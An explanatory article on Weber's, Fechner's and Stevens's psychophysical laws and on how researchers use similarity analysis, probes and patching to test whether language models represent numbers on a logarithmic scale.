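# Psychophysical laws and how neural networks represent number, size, time and probability

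## What do the laws of Weber, Fechner and Stevens say, and what would it mean for a network to obey them?

Psychophysics is the quantitative study of how physical quantities relate to the sensations and judgments they produce. In a typical experiment, a person compares two weights or two tones and says which is heavier or louder. From many such answers, the psychophysicist works out how perceived heaviness or loudness changes with the physical stimulus. The field dates from 1860, when the German physicist Gustav Fechner published *Elements of Psychophysics*. Its best-known laws are Weber's, Fechner's, and a later alternative from the American psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens. They apply to magnitudes, which are quantities that can be ordered from less to more, such as weights, loudnesses, numbers, counts, lengths, durations and probabilities.

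Neural networks handle magnitudes too. A language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, forms one internal pattern of activity for "7" and another for "700". Such patterns might be evenly spaced, like the marks on a ruler, or crowd together towards the high end, like the marks on a slide rule, or follow no single scale. Researchers have begun to use the psychophysical laws to find out which. The laws are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement about networks depends on the differences between them.

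### Weber's law

Under Weber's law, the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in a magnitude that an observer detects at a set rate of success, is proportional to that magnitude. Ernst Weber found this pattern with lifted weights. A person who can just tell 105 grams from 100 needs 210 grams to notice a change from 200. In symbols, ΔS = wS, where S is the magnitude, ΔS is the just-noticeable difference and w is a constant called the Weber fraction, which is smaller for finer senses. Lubashevsky (2018), in *Psychophysical laws as reflection of mental space properties*, gives typical human values of 0.04 for the length of lines, 0.08 for brightness and 0.1 for loudness.

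An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just tell 100 from 120, and 1,000 from 1,200, but will mostly guess between 1,000 and 1,020, even though that gap is also 20. Each just-noticeable step multiplies the magnitude by 1.2, so a sequence starting at 1 runs 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on. *The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) derives from Weber's law that the number of steps between any two magnitudes a and b is log(b/a) / log(1 + w), where w is the Weber fraction. From 1 to 1,000 there are therefore log(1,000) / log(1.2), or about 38, steps, with 12.6 between 1 and 10, 12.6 between 10 and 100, and 12.6 between 100 and 1,000.

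As Dzhafarov and Colonius stress, the experimenter chooses the success rate used to define the Weber fraction, and the fraction changes with that choice. If the observer above needs a 20% difference to be right 75% of the time, then, assuming bell-shaped noise on a logarithmic scale, the same observer needs a 41% difference to be right 90% of the time. Weber fractions from a network and a person are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same success rate.

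Weber's law fails for very weak stimuli, where a fixed amount of background noise is much larger than the proportional term. Psychophysicists often write ΔS = wS + η to allow for this noise.

### Fechner's logarithm

Weber's law describes answers. It leaves open how strong any sensation is, and that was the question Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics*, wanted to settle. Fechner's starting point was that equal ratios between stimuli go with equal differences between sensations. Let a stimulus S grow by a tiny amount dS, and let the sensation M grow by dM as a result. Then

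dM = k · dS/S,

where k is a constant that depends on the units. To get the whole sensation, one adds up all the tiny increments from the threshold S₀, the point at which the stimulus first becomes perceptible. That sum is an integral, and the integral of 1/S is a logarithm:

M = k · log(S/S₀).

Fechner illustrated the result with a table of base-10 logarithms. The logarithm rises by 0.0414 from 10 to 11, from 100 to 110, and from 1,000 to 1,100. But adding 10 raises the logarithm from 1 to 1.3010 when the starting number is 10, and only from 3 to 3.0043 when it is 1,000.

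Generations of critics thought this derivation was a mistake because Fechner assumed that all just-noticeable differences feel equally large and then treated these finite steps as if they were infinitely small. The shortcut does introduce an error. With a Weber fraction of 0.20, it gives 34.5 steps between 1 and 1,000, while the correct count is 37.9. But Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that Fechner never needed the shortcut, because his book contains two assumptions that give the logarithmic law without using just-noticeable differences. The first is that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio. The second is that felt differences add up along the scale, so the difference from a to c is the difference from a to b plus that from b to c. Any function that satisfies both must turn multiplication into addition, and the logarithm is the only well-behaved function that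 does.

Weber's law describes responses, and Fechner's law describes distances on an internal scale. Either can be true while the other is false, so showing that a network obeys one does not show that it obeys the other.

### Stevens's power law

A century later Stevens tried to measure sensation directly, by asking for numbers. The experimenter shows a light, calls its brightness 10, and then shows other lights. A light that looks twice as bright should get 20. Averaged over observers, the answers fitted a power law better than a logarithm:

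M = k · S^b,

where b is the Stevens exponent. It varies enormously between senses. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, cite 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for electric shock to the fingertips. For the length of a line the exponent is 1. Doubling the light therefore makes it look only 1.26 times as bright, doubling a line makes it look twice as long, and doubling the current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong.

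An exponent of 1 gives a linear scale. As the exponent falls towards 0, the power law approaches a logarithm, up to a constant and a change of units, because S^b is then very nearly 1 + b · ln S. The table shows what share of the internal distance between 1 and 1,000 each tenfold range takes up.

| Internal scale | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (b = 1) | 0.9% | 9.0% | 90.1% |
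| Power, b = 0.33 | 13.0% | 27.7% | 59.3% |
| Power, b = 0.01 | 32.6% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| Logarithmic | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A scale with equal or nearly equal shares is log-compressive, meaning that equal ratios are about equally far apart on it. No experiment with realistic error bars could distinguish the bottom two rows.

Stevens's exponents deserve some caution. The exponent for brightness can be 0.33, 0.5 or even 1, depending on the size and duration of the light. Averaging hides large differences between people, and ratings drift towards the middle of the range the observer has recently seen, an effect called central tendency. Even so, Stevens presented the power law as a refutation of Fechner, and line length shows why. People discriminate lengths roughly as Weber's law requires, which on Fechner's account implies a logarithmic scale, but they rate a line of double length as twice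 as long.

### Slope and noise

The way out of this conflict is to notice that telling two things apart depends on more than how far apart they lie. Internal values fluctuate. An observer notices a change when the internal value moves by more than its usual fluctuation, so

sensitivity = slope of the internal scale / standard deviation of the noise,

and the just-noticeable difference is inversely proportional to sensitivity. Weber's law requires sensitivity to fall as 1/S. Quite different combinations of slope and noise deliver that.

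The observer with the Weber fraction of 0.20 could have either of two internal scales. The first is the natural logarithm, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.18 everywhere. On this scale, the distance from 100 to 120 is 0.18, and so is the distance from 1,000 to 1,200, so both changes equal one standard deviation and are equally hard to notice. The second scale is linear, with noise that grows in proportion to the magnitude, so its standard deviation is 20 at 100 and 200 at 1,000. The distances are now 20 and 200, and each again equals one standard deviation. The observer's answers follow Weber's law in both cases and hardly differ near threshold. Psychologists call proportional noise scalar variability. Its signature is a constant coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

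Zhou and colleagues add a less familiar example, a squared logarithm with the noise of random nerve impulses, whose count has a variance equal to its mean. This also gives Weber's law exactly. Any smoothly rising scale will do so if the noise at each point equals the slope there divided by the sensitivity that Weber's law requires, so we cannot identify the scale from discrimination data alone.

They solve this by adding a second kind of measurement. They assume that a rating reflects the average internal value, while discrimination reflects both the slope of that average and the noise. If ratings follow a power law with exponent b and discrimination follows Weber's law, then the noise must also grow as S^b, in proportion to the average internal value. This works for every exponent, so Weber and Stevens can both be right about the same sense. Fechner's logarithm still describes the total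 sensitivity added up between two stimuli, which may be what people report when they compare widely separated stimuli instead of rating one at a time.

The evidence for the scheme is decent but not decisive. Zhou and colleagues used published thresholds for sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and two kinds of loudness to predict people's ratings in other experiments. The curves fit well, but they adjusted three free parameters to match those ratings, which makes a good fit easier to get. More independent evidence comes from an older loudness experiment they cite, in which the spread of people's ratings was nearly proportional to the average rating across a wide range of intensities.

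### Number in people and animals

Number is a closer comparison for a language model than loudness or brightness, because it doesn't pass through a sense organ, which may do the compressing for the other two. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how educated adults decide which of two digits is larger. People might look the answer up in memory, count from one digit to the other, or compare the digits much as they compare two weights. Adults answered faster when the digits were further apart, just as they do when physical stimuli differ more, and looking up stored answers would not obviously produce this pattern.

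An evenly spaced scale with constant noise would also produce this distance effect, so the effect alone is not evidence of compression. People also compare 2 with 3 faster than 8 with 9. This size effect requires either a compressed scale or noise that grows with the number, but it does not show which of the two is responsible.

In *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, Nieder and Miller (2003) recorded from the brains of two rhesus monkeys trained to look at a display of dots, remember the number for a second, and release a lever if a later display had the same number. The size and position of the dots varied so that the monkeys could not rely on the look of the picture. For each number, Nieder and Miller plotted how often a monkey accepted other numbers as a match. They drew these curves on a linear scale, on power scales with exponents of 0.5 and 0.33, and on a logarithmic scale, to see which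 scale made them symmetrical bells of equal width. A bell curve accounted for 93% of the variation on the linear scale and 98% on the logarithmic one.

The difference between the scales was clearer in the neurons. Of 352 cells in the prefrontal cortex, 131 responded to a preferred number while the monkey looked at the dots. For these cells, the fit was 0.72 on the linear scale, 0.83 and 0.86 on the power scales, and 0.89 on the logarithmic scale, where the width of the curves also stayed about constant. The monkeys' Weber fractions were 0.37 for numbers below the target and 0.33 for numbers above it.

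Dehaene, in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (2003), welcomed the result as support for a logarithmic "mental number line", an internal scale on which the brain places quantities. He had earlier argued that the linear and logarithmic models make essentially the same predictions for behaviour, so only something like neural recordings could tell them apart. The recordings favour compression, but how much is less certain, because the neurons covered only the numbers 1 to 5 and the power scale with exponent 0.33 did nearly as well as the logarithm. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* also reports that pigeon neurons discriminated numbers most evenly when the distance between numbers is measured on a logarithmic scale.

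Whether people place numbers logarithmically or linearly depends on age, schooling and task. In one common test, a person marks where a number belongs on a line. Dehaene and colleagues gave this test to the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words. According to the summary in *Money counts*, participants placed Mundurucu numerals logarithmically whether or not they had been to school, but those with more years of education placed Portuguese numerals linearly. Dehaene (2007) speculates that learning number symbols makes the mental number line both more precise and more linear. That is hard to reconcile with three experiments in *More linear than log?*, in which children aged 3 to 5, who had had little schooling, placed sets of objects more linearly than logarithmically. Some critics doubt that the task measures an internal scale, because people can solve it by judging proportions,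 such as "a bit past halfway".

There is no simple human benchmark for language models. The best evidence for compression comes from animals looking at dots, but language models mostly process numbers as written symbols, and educated people can behave as if their scale were linear when they work with symbols.

### What there is to measure inside a network

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single digits, and the split differs between models. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) used 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents 25 of them as single tokens, while Mistral-7B-Instruct splits every one into several.

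Both of these models turn each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and pass the lists through 32 processing stages called layers. Every layer updates every list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. A hidden state is the list for one token at one layer. We can treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and measure the distance between the points for "100" and "120". The readout is the later computation that turns such a representation into an answer.

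Besides measuring distances between hidden states, researchers study them in two main ways, probing and patching. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to read a quantity out of the hidden states, for instance to recover 700 from the state for "700". A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers use patching, which means changing a hidden state while the network is running. For example, they might push the state for "47" in the direction that increases the probe's output and see whether the network's answer to "which is larger?" changes. Neuroscientists can rarely intervene so precisely in a brain.

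### Spacing, noise and behaviour

"The network obeys Weber's law" can mean that its internal spacing is compressed, that its noise scales with magnitude, or that its answers depend on ratios. The slope-to-noise formula shows that none of these alone implies another.

The claim about spacing is Fechner's law applied to hidden states. It holds if the states for 10 and 100 are about as far apart as those for 100 and 1,000. One can check this by measuring the distances between states, without testing the network on a task. Efficient coding is the theory that a system with limited capacity represents common values more finely than rare ones. It predicts this spacing because small numbers are far more common in text than large ones.

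Noise is harder to carry over to networks. A network given the same text twice computes the same hidden states, apart from rounding, so researchers need a substitute for the trial-to-trial fluctuation that psychophysicists take for granted. A follow-up paper, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), placed each number in five different sentences and measured how widely the number's hidden states scattered around their average. Under scalar variability, the scatter would grow in direct proportion to the number, with an exponent of 1. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it instead shrank slightly as the numbers grew, with an exponent between −0.03 and −0.05. Along the direction in which the states for different numbers differ most, the exponent was between −0.09 and −0.21.

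Cacioli concludes that these models have the compressed spacing of biological systems without the matching noise. The measurements do show that spacing and noise can vary independently, but an exponent of 1, meaning noise proportional to the number, is the wrong target for a scale that is already logarithmic. On a logarithmic scale, constant noise produces Weber's law. Proportional noise, which produces the law on a linear scale, would make discrimination worsen much faster than the law predicts. If the scatter across sentences acts as noise at all, an exponent near 0 is close to what Weber's law requires. The steeper decline along the main direction is a real departure from the law, though milder than the paper's title suggests. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct's exponent of −0.19, the implied Weber fraction would shrink to about a quarter of its size between 1 and 1,000, so the model could in principle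 separate large numbers more finely, relative to their size, than small ones.

The behavioural claim is about the network's answers. A ratio effect means that accuracy depends on the ratio of two magnitudes and not on their difference, so 100 against 120 is as hard as 1,000 against 1,200. Compressed spacing does not guarantee a ratio effect. On a logarithmic scale, 999 and 1,000 are about 690 times closer together than 1 and 2, but without noise a precise enough readout would still pick the larger number every time. A network might also ignore the scale and compare numerals digit by digit, as people do on paper, and then the ratio would hardly matter. A network that shows a ratio effect need not have a compressed scale, since a linear scale with noise that grows in proportion to magnitude would also produce one.

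## How can a network's internal scale be measured?

Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis to compare the layout of brain activity with the predictions of rival theories, and the method works on a network's hidden states with few changes. A researcher records the hidden state for each of a set of numbers, measures the distance between every pair of states, and finds which scale best predicts those distances. Cacioli used this procedure on Llama and Mistral, and also tested the models' answers and intervened on their hidden states. Other researchers have used shorter methods, each of which can fail in a different way.

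### From sentences to distances

The test numbers have to span a wide range. A logarithm is almost straight between 500 and 600, so numbers from that range cannot show whether a scale is logarithmic or linear. Single digits are also a poor choice, because close pairs such as 8 and 9 tend to have both a small difference and a ratio near 1. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.84 between the difference and the smaller-to-larger ratio across the 36 pairs of digits from 1 to 9. Cacioli's 26 numbers are every whole number from 1 to 10, then 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000.

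The researcher puts each number into five carrier sentences, which are fixed sentences with a gap, such as "The number [N] is a quantity". The researcher then runs the network on each sentence and records the hidden state at the number's token in every layer. If the software splits the number into several tokens, the state should come from the last one, because the network hasn't processed the whole number before then. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) instead used a copying prompt of the form "7=7, 85=85, 12=12, 940=", took the hidden state at the final equals sign, and kept only the numbers that the model then copied correctly. That state may reflect the number the model is about to write more than the one it has just read.

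Averaging the five states for each number reduces the influence of any one sentence. The researcher then measures the distance between each pair of averages and records the results in a table called the distance matrix. For 26 numbers, there are 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 distances. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, here in 4,096 dimensions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two states, so it ignores their lengths as vectors. Cacioli used both because a result that held for only one might reflect vector length.

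Averaging over five sentences leaves some variation, which makes the measured distances too large because two imprecise estimates of the same point almost never coincide. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, recommend a correction for brain recordings that would also work here. The correction is to estimate the difference between two states twice, from separate sets of sentences, and multiply the two estimates coordinate by coordinate. Variation that the two sets do not share then cancels on average.

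### Fitting rival scales

Each candidate scale predicts a distance matrix of its own. For two numbers m and n, the models are

- linear: d = c + k · |m − n|
- logarithmic: d = c + k · |log m − log n|
- power: d = c + k · |m^b − n^b|

where b is the Stevens exponent, k converts the units, and c allows any two different numbers to lie some minimum distance apart. The computer picks the values of c, k and, for the power model, b that make the squared errors smallest.

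The scales can be told apart by comparing the distance between 1 and 10 with the distance between 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale the two distances are equal. On a linear scale they are 9 and 900, so the second is 100 times the first. On a power scale with an exponent of 0.5 they are about 2.2 and 21.6, so the second is 10 times the first. The table extends this to four numbers, with invented measurements made by adding small errors to a logarithmic scale.

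| Pair | Invented distance | Linear | Power, b = 0.5 | Power, b = 0.1 | Logarithmic (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.21 | 9 | 2.2 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 10 and 100 | 0.19 | 90 | 6.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 0.22 | 900 | 21.6 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 1 and 100 | 0.38 | 99 | 9.0 | 0.58 | 2 |
| 10 and 1,000 | 0.41 | 990 | 28.5 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 1 and 1,000 | 0.60 | 999 | 30.6 | 1.00 | 3 |
| **R²** | | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
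| **Rank correlation** | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

R² is the share of the variation in the measured distances that the fitted model accounts for. The best logarithmic fit here is d = 0.01 + 0.195 · log₁₀(n/m), where n is the larger number, and its predictions are all within 0.02 of the measured distances. Spearman's rank correlation uses less information, because it ranks the measured and predicted distances separately from shortest to longest and correlates only the ranks. A value of 1 means that the two orders match perfectly.

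R² separates the four scales clearly, but the rank correlation hardly does. The linear and square-root scales get the same rank correlation, and an exponent of 0.1 scores slightly higher than the logarithm that generated the data. With 325 distances there are more ranks to compare, so a rank correlation can distinguish a linear scale from a strongly compressed one, but similar compressed scales still put the distances in nearly the same order. Cacioli concedes that any smooth compression would give similar rank correlations, and so claims only that the distances are log-compressive.

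Ranks are popular anyway because hidden states may lie along a curve. If numbers are spaced evenly around a semicircle, the straight line between the two ends is only 64% as long as the path around the curve, while the line between neighbours is almost as long as the path between them. In a direct fit, this shortfall would make the linear scale fit worse, even though the spacing along the curve is even. It wouldn't affect the rank correlation, since a longer stretch of the semicircle always has a longer straight line across it. For this kind of reason, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, advise researchers to compare ranks unless they have grounds to trust the exact distances. Modell and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose a theory that might avoid this problem, in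 which cosine similarity can reveal the length of the shortest path along the curve. It seems sensible to report both R² and the rank correlation, and to be suspicious when they disagree.

### Testing the fit

The 325 distances are not independent, because each number takes part in 25 of them. A single unusual hidden state therefore affects 25 distances at once, and an ordinary significance test would greatly overstate the evidence.

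The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling numbers instead of distances. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) describes the procedure. The test computes the correlation between the two matrices, randomly reassigns the labels of one matrix (so the row and column for "7" might now belong to "300"), and computes the correlation again. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of them that gave a correlation at least as high as the original. Cacioli used 10,000 shuffles. The four-number example could never reach significance. Four labels have only 24 orders, and reversing them leaves the logarithmic predictions unchanged, so p cannot fall below 2/24, or about 0.08.

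A significant Mantel test shows only that the distances are related to the scale. Linear and logarithmic distances both grow as numbers move apart, so both scales will usually pass, and Nili and colleagues warn against using label shuffling to decide between models. When there are too few subjects to compare, they recommend using the bootstrap to make that decision. The bootstrap draws 26 numbers at random from the original 26 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then computes how well each scale fits the distances among the drawn numbers, leaving out the zero distances between a number and its own copy, and repeats the whole process many times. If the logarithmic scale fits better than the linear one in nearly every draw, its lead does not depend on a few unusual numbers.

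The Mantel test also gives false positives when two properties each vary smoothly along a third. Guillot and Rousset simulated pairs of unrelated variables that both drifted gradually across a map. With strong drift, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of 25% to 40%, and up to 55% with 200 locations. A partial Mantel test, which is supposed to control for a third distance matrix, did not fix this. Magnitude, word frequency and number of digits all drift along the number line, so a partial Mantel test is a bad way to find out which of them explains the hidden states.

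To choose between models with different numbers of adjustable values, researchers often use Akaike's information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood),

where the likelihood is the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better. The first term is a penalty for flexibility, which the power model needs, because with an exponent close to 0 it can imitate the logarithm and so will always fit about as well or better.

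The linear and logarithmic models have the same penalty, so AIC ranks them in the same order as R² and adds no new evidence. In a least-squares fit, the difference in AIC grows in proportion to the number of data points, so counting 325 distances instead of 26 numbers exaggerates it by a factor of 12.5. The comparison between the logarithm and the power law is distorted more, because the penalty is then far too small. In *Model selection with multiple regression on distance matrices leads to incorrect inferences*, Franckowiak, Panasci and colleagues (2017) simulated data in which one variable mattered and four were irrelevant. With distances among 300 items, the model with the best AIC contained all four irrelevant variables more than 76% of the time. The researchers advise against using AIC on distance matrices at all, and nobody knows the correct number of data points to use instead.

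Cross-validation is safer because an exponent that fits only by chance will predict new distances badly. Researchers divide the numbers into groups, fit the exponent to the distances among some of the numbers, and predict the distances among the rest. They then repeat this with a different group held out. Schütt and colleagues would divide 26 stimuli into four groups.

### Projecting the states onto one axis

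One can also look for a number line directly in the network's hidden states, without working with distances. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most. Projecting every state onto that direction gives each number a single position, which shows whether the numbers are in the right order and how they are spaced. PCA uses no information about what the numbers mean, so it can't impose the right order on them. But the main direction may have nothing to do with magnitude, since it could reflect how many tokens each number takes up. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, caution that the simple patterns PCA produces are often misleading.

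One such pattern is the horseshoe, an arch that can appear when ordered data are plotted in two dimensions, even if the underlying order is a simple line. According to *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), textbooks attribute it to data in which only the distances between near neighbours are accurate. The bend may also be real. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curved shapes for quantities such as temperature, and model outputs that changed smoothly when the experimenters moved the hidden states along the curve. Whether or not the bend is real, projecting the curve onto one axis squeezes the numbers together wherever the curve turns away from that axis, which can look like compression.

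Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction that varies most closely with a target the researcher supplies, here the numbers themselves. AlQuabeh and colleagues found that PLS preserved the order of the numbers well but showed less compression than PCA. They attributed this to the target, because matching positions to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 favours directions on which the numbers are linearly spaced. PLS is therefore a reasonable way to test whether a network keeps numbers in order, but not to measure how it spaces them.

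AlQuabeh and colleagues summarize spacing in a single figure, the scaling-rate index. They take clusters of numbers around successive powers of 10, average the positions in each cluster, and measure the steps between the averages. The index is the ratio of each step to the one before. If 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sit at positions 2, 5, 8 and 11, every step is 3, so the index is 1, which means the scale is logarithmic. On a linear scale the steps would be 90, 900 and 9,000, and the index would be 10. A square-root scale gives 3.16, and a value below 1 means the scale is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

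AlQuabeh and colleagues write the index as β, but Cacioli uses β for the Stevens exponent, so a β of 1 means a logarithmic scale in the first paper and a linear scale in the second. For a power law, the Stevens exponent is the base-10 logarithm of the index, so an index of 3.16 corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. The index works only when the numbers are in roughly the right order. If 1,000 lands below 100, one of the steps is negative and the ratio of steps is meaningless. AlQuabeh and colleagues disregard the index where the order is poor.

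### Probes

A regression probe predicts a number from its hidden state. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used ridge regression, which chooses a list of weights w and a constant c to minimise

Σ (log₂ n − w · h − c)² + λ|w|²,

where h is the hidden state for the number n, and λ penalises large weights. They trained on 80% of a set of addition problems, with numbers from 2 to 10 digits long, and kept 10% for validation and 10% for the final test. The target was log₂ n throughout. "Linearly" in their title thus means that a weighted sum of the hidden state recovers the logarithm of the number. Cacioli cites the paper as evidence for linear targets over logarithmic ones, but Zhu and colleagues never ran that comparison.

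Even a probe that recovered n itself would not show that the numbers lie evenly along a straight line. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state holds n and another holds log n. One linear probe can then recover n perfectly and another can recover log n perfectly, although the states lie on a curve. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small neural network as a probe and found no clear advantage over the linear one. This is good evidence that a weighted sum is enough to recover the number, but it doesn't show how the numbers are spaced.

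Newer probes can handle curved representations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a family of linear probes for different values of a quantity. Their directions turn as the value changes, so no single direction works over the whole range. The probe in Modell's *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) learns both its weights and the feature it predicts, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between n and log n beforehand.

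A more basic problem is that a probe with enough weights can fit any set of numbers. With 26 averaged states of 4,096 dimensions each, the probe has 26 equations to satisfy and 4,097 values to adjust, so it can fit the numbers perfectly, and generally could even if they were randomly shuffled. Cacioli acknowledges that this is why his probe reached an R² of 1.0 at every layer. A fair test uses numbers the probe wasn't trained on. Testing on new sentences with the same numbers is not enough, because a probe that has learned to recognise "300" in four sentences will probably recognise it in a fifth.

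A probe that works on new numbers may still fail on a different notation. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that probes trained on ordinary numerals lost much of their accuracy on scientific notation, and vice versa. A probe that works for "580" but fails for "5.8 × 10²" depends on features of one notation and may not measure magnitude at all.

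### Ratings and comparisons

The methods so far need access to hidden states, which the companies behind most leading models do not provide. Researchers can instead ask any model to rate the similarity of pairs of numbers, such as 3 and 30, on a scale from 0 to 10, enter the replies in a distance matrix, and analyse it as before. Nili and colleagues list such judgments among the usual sources of distance matrices for people. The resulting scale reflects both the internal representation and any habits the model has in using rating scales.

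A method closer to Stevens's is to ask for the magnitude itself. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had LLMs estimate the ratio of two lines, the position of a marker, the distance across a maze and the duration of a conversation. They fitted several mathematical models of an observer to the answers, some with a logarithmic step and some without. In one, the estimate is a weighted average of the stimulus and a prior expectation, which produces central tendency. Plotted against the stimulus, these estimates form a straight line with a shallow slope, but many cruder strategies would produce the same line. Ma and colleagues therefore blurred the images to see whether the LLMs gave more weight to the prior, as the theory predicts when evidence is less reliable.

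Researchers measure discrimination by giving the network two magnitudes and asking which is larger. Comparing Arabic digits is usually too easy, so Cacioli's main task mixed formats, as in "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". It used 50 pairs for each combination of five base magnitudes and six ratios between 1.05 and 3, for a total of 1,500 pairs. Because every ratio occurs at every base magnitude, researchers can fit one curve that depends on the ratio and another that depends on the difference, and see which predicts the answers better.

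The plot of correct answers against the ratio is the psychometric function. For an observer who obeys Weber's law with bell-shaped noise,

probability correct = Φ(ln(ratio) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and s measures the noise. With a Weber fraction of 0.20 at the usual 75% standard, s is 0.27. This observer is right 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05, 75% at 1.2 and 93% at 1.5. *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models* (2018) reads the threshold off such a curve for a network that compares groups of objects in pictures. The network reached 75% at a ratio of about 1.11 when the groups were intermingled, a Weber fraction of 0.11. A model that answers nearly everything correctly leaves the threshold outside the tested range, and the estimate becomes very uncertain.

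Scoring only a model's final answer loses information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researcher can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. The extra information matters because many models are biased toward an answer because of its position. Yuchi and colleagues found two models that almost always chose the second number, whatever the numbers were.

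Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.80 when the larger number is in position A, and 0.60 when the same pair is swapped. It answers "A" both times and scores 50%, the same as guessing. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the two probabilities become 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the preference for position A. Half their difference, 0.49, is the preference for the larger number, and without the position bias the model would pick the larger number 62% of the time. Presenting every pair in both orders separates sensitivity from bias, a distinction psychologists draw in signal detection theory.

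A person's Weber fraction reflects trial-to-trial noise, which a network lacks. Sampling a network's answers at random makes them vary, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. But this randomness enters after the internal computation has finished, so it doesn't measure noise on the internal scale. Changing the temperature can also alter sensitivity and bias together, as Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* after running three models through 168,000 trials of judging facts.

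The experimenter must therefore introduce the variation by changing the pairs, the wording or the amount of blur. A network's Weber fraction then describes how consistently it handles that particular set of questions. Wording the questions more awkwardly would raise the fraction even if the internal scale stayed the same.

### Patching

Only patching can show whether a network uses its internal scale to produce an answer. Zhu and colleagues did it in two ways. In the first, they ran Mistral on an addition problem, ran it again with the first number replaced by 9,999, and copied one hidden state from the second run into the first. They measured the effect as

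|patched answer − original answer| / |answer with 9,999 − original answer|.

The answer to 5,678 + 1,234 is 6,912, and the answer to 9,999 + 1,234 is 11,233. Copying over the state at the first digit changed the answer from 6,912 to 10,912. That is 4,000 of the 4,321 difference, an effect of 0.93.

The second method tests whether a particular direction carries magnitude. They scaled a probe's weights to length 1 and added a multiple of the resulting vector to the hidden state. If the direction carries magnitude, the network should then answer with a larger number. They compared the success rate of this push with that of a push in a random direction and one that only lengthened the existing state. Cacioli applied a similar push at four strengths to 200 comparison questions and recorded how much the answer probabilities changed. The specificity ratio is this change divided by the average change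 from ten random directions. A ratio near 1 means that the magnitude direction had about the same effect as a random one.

Random directions are a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/64, so a random push will usually have little effect along the directions the network uses. A larger effect from the probe's direction shows that this direction matters, but it might encode the numeral's length or frequency instead of its magnitude. Pushing along directions that encode length and frequency would be a stricter comparison. With only ten random directions, the magnitude direction would also have the largest effect one time in eleven even if it were no different from the others.

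A push that has no effect is even harder to interpret. Cacioli's planned test used plain digits, on which the models were already right at least 97% of the time, so the answers had little room to change. A push in a straight line can also move a hidden state off the curve where the network's own states lie. And a network may use magnitude through several directions at once, so changing only one would do little.

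## Do language models place numbers on a logarithmic scale?

Most measurements of hidden states suggest a compressed scale, and several suggest one that is close to logarithmic. The literature still describes a dispute between "linear" and "logarithmic" findings. Much of this dispute comes from a misunderstanding of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, whose title says that language models encode numbers "linearly".

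### What the linear probes recovered

Zhu and colleagues applied their ridge probes to LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, with 1,000 addition problems for each length of number. The probes predicted the two numbers and the model's own answer from the hidden states. At every layer, the predictions correlated very closely with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of them.

The two results are compatible because the target was the base-2 logarithm of the number, and the numbers ran from 10 to almost 10 billion. Over that range, the logarithms have a standard deviation of about 8.6. A probe with an R² of 0.999 would typically miss the logarithm by 0.27, an error of about 21% in the number itself, and its estimate would be within 1% of the number only about 4% of the time. A probe that recovered only the number of digits would already reach an R² of 0.99. A high correlation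 over such a wide range is therefore weak evidence of precision. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, take the gap between correlation and precision as a sign that a linear code is not enough, and argue that models represent numbers digit by digit.

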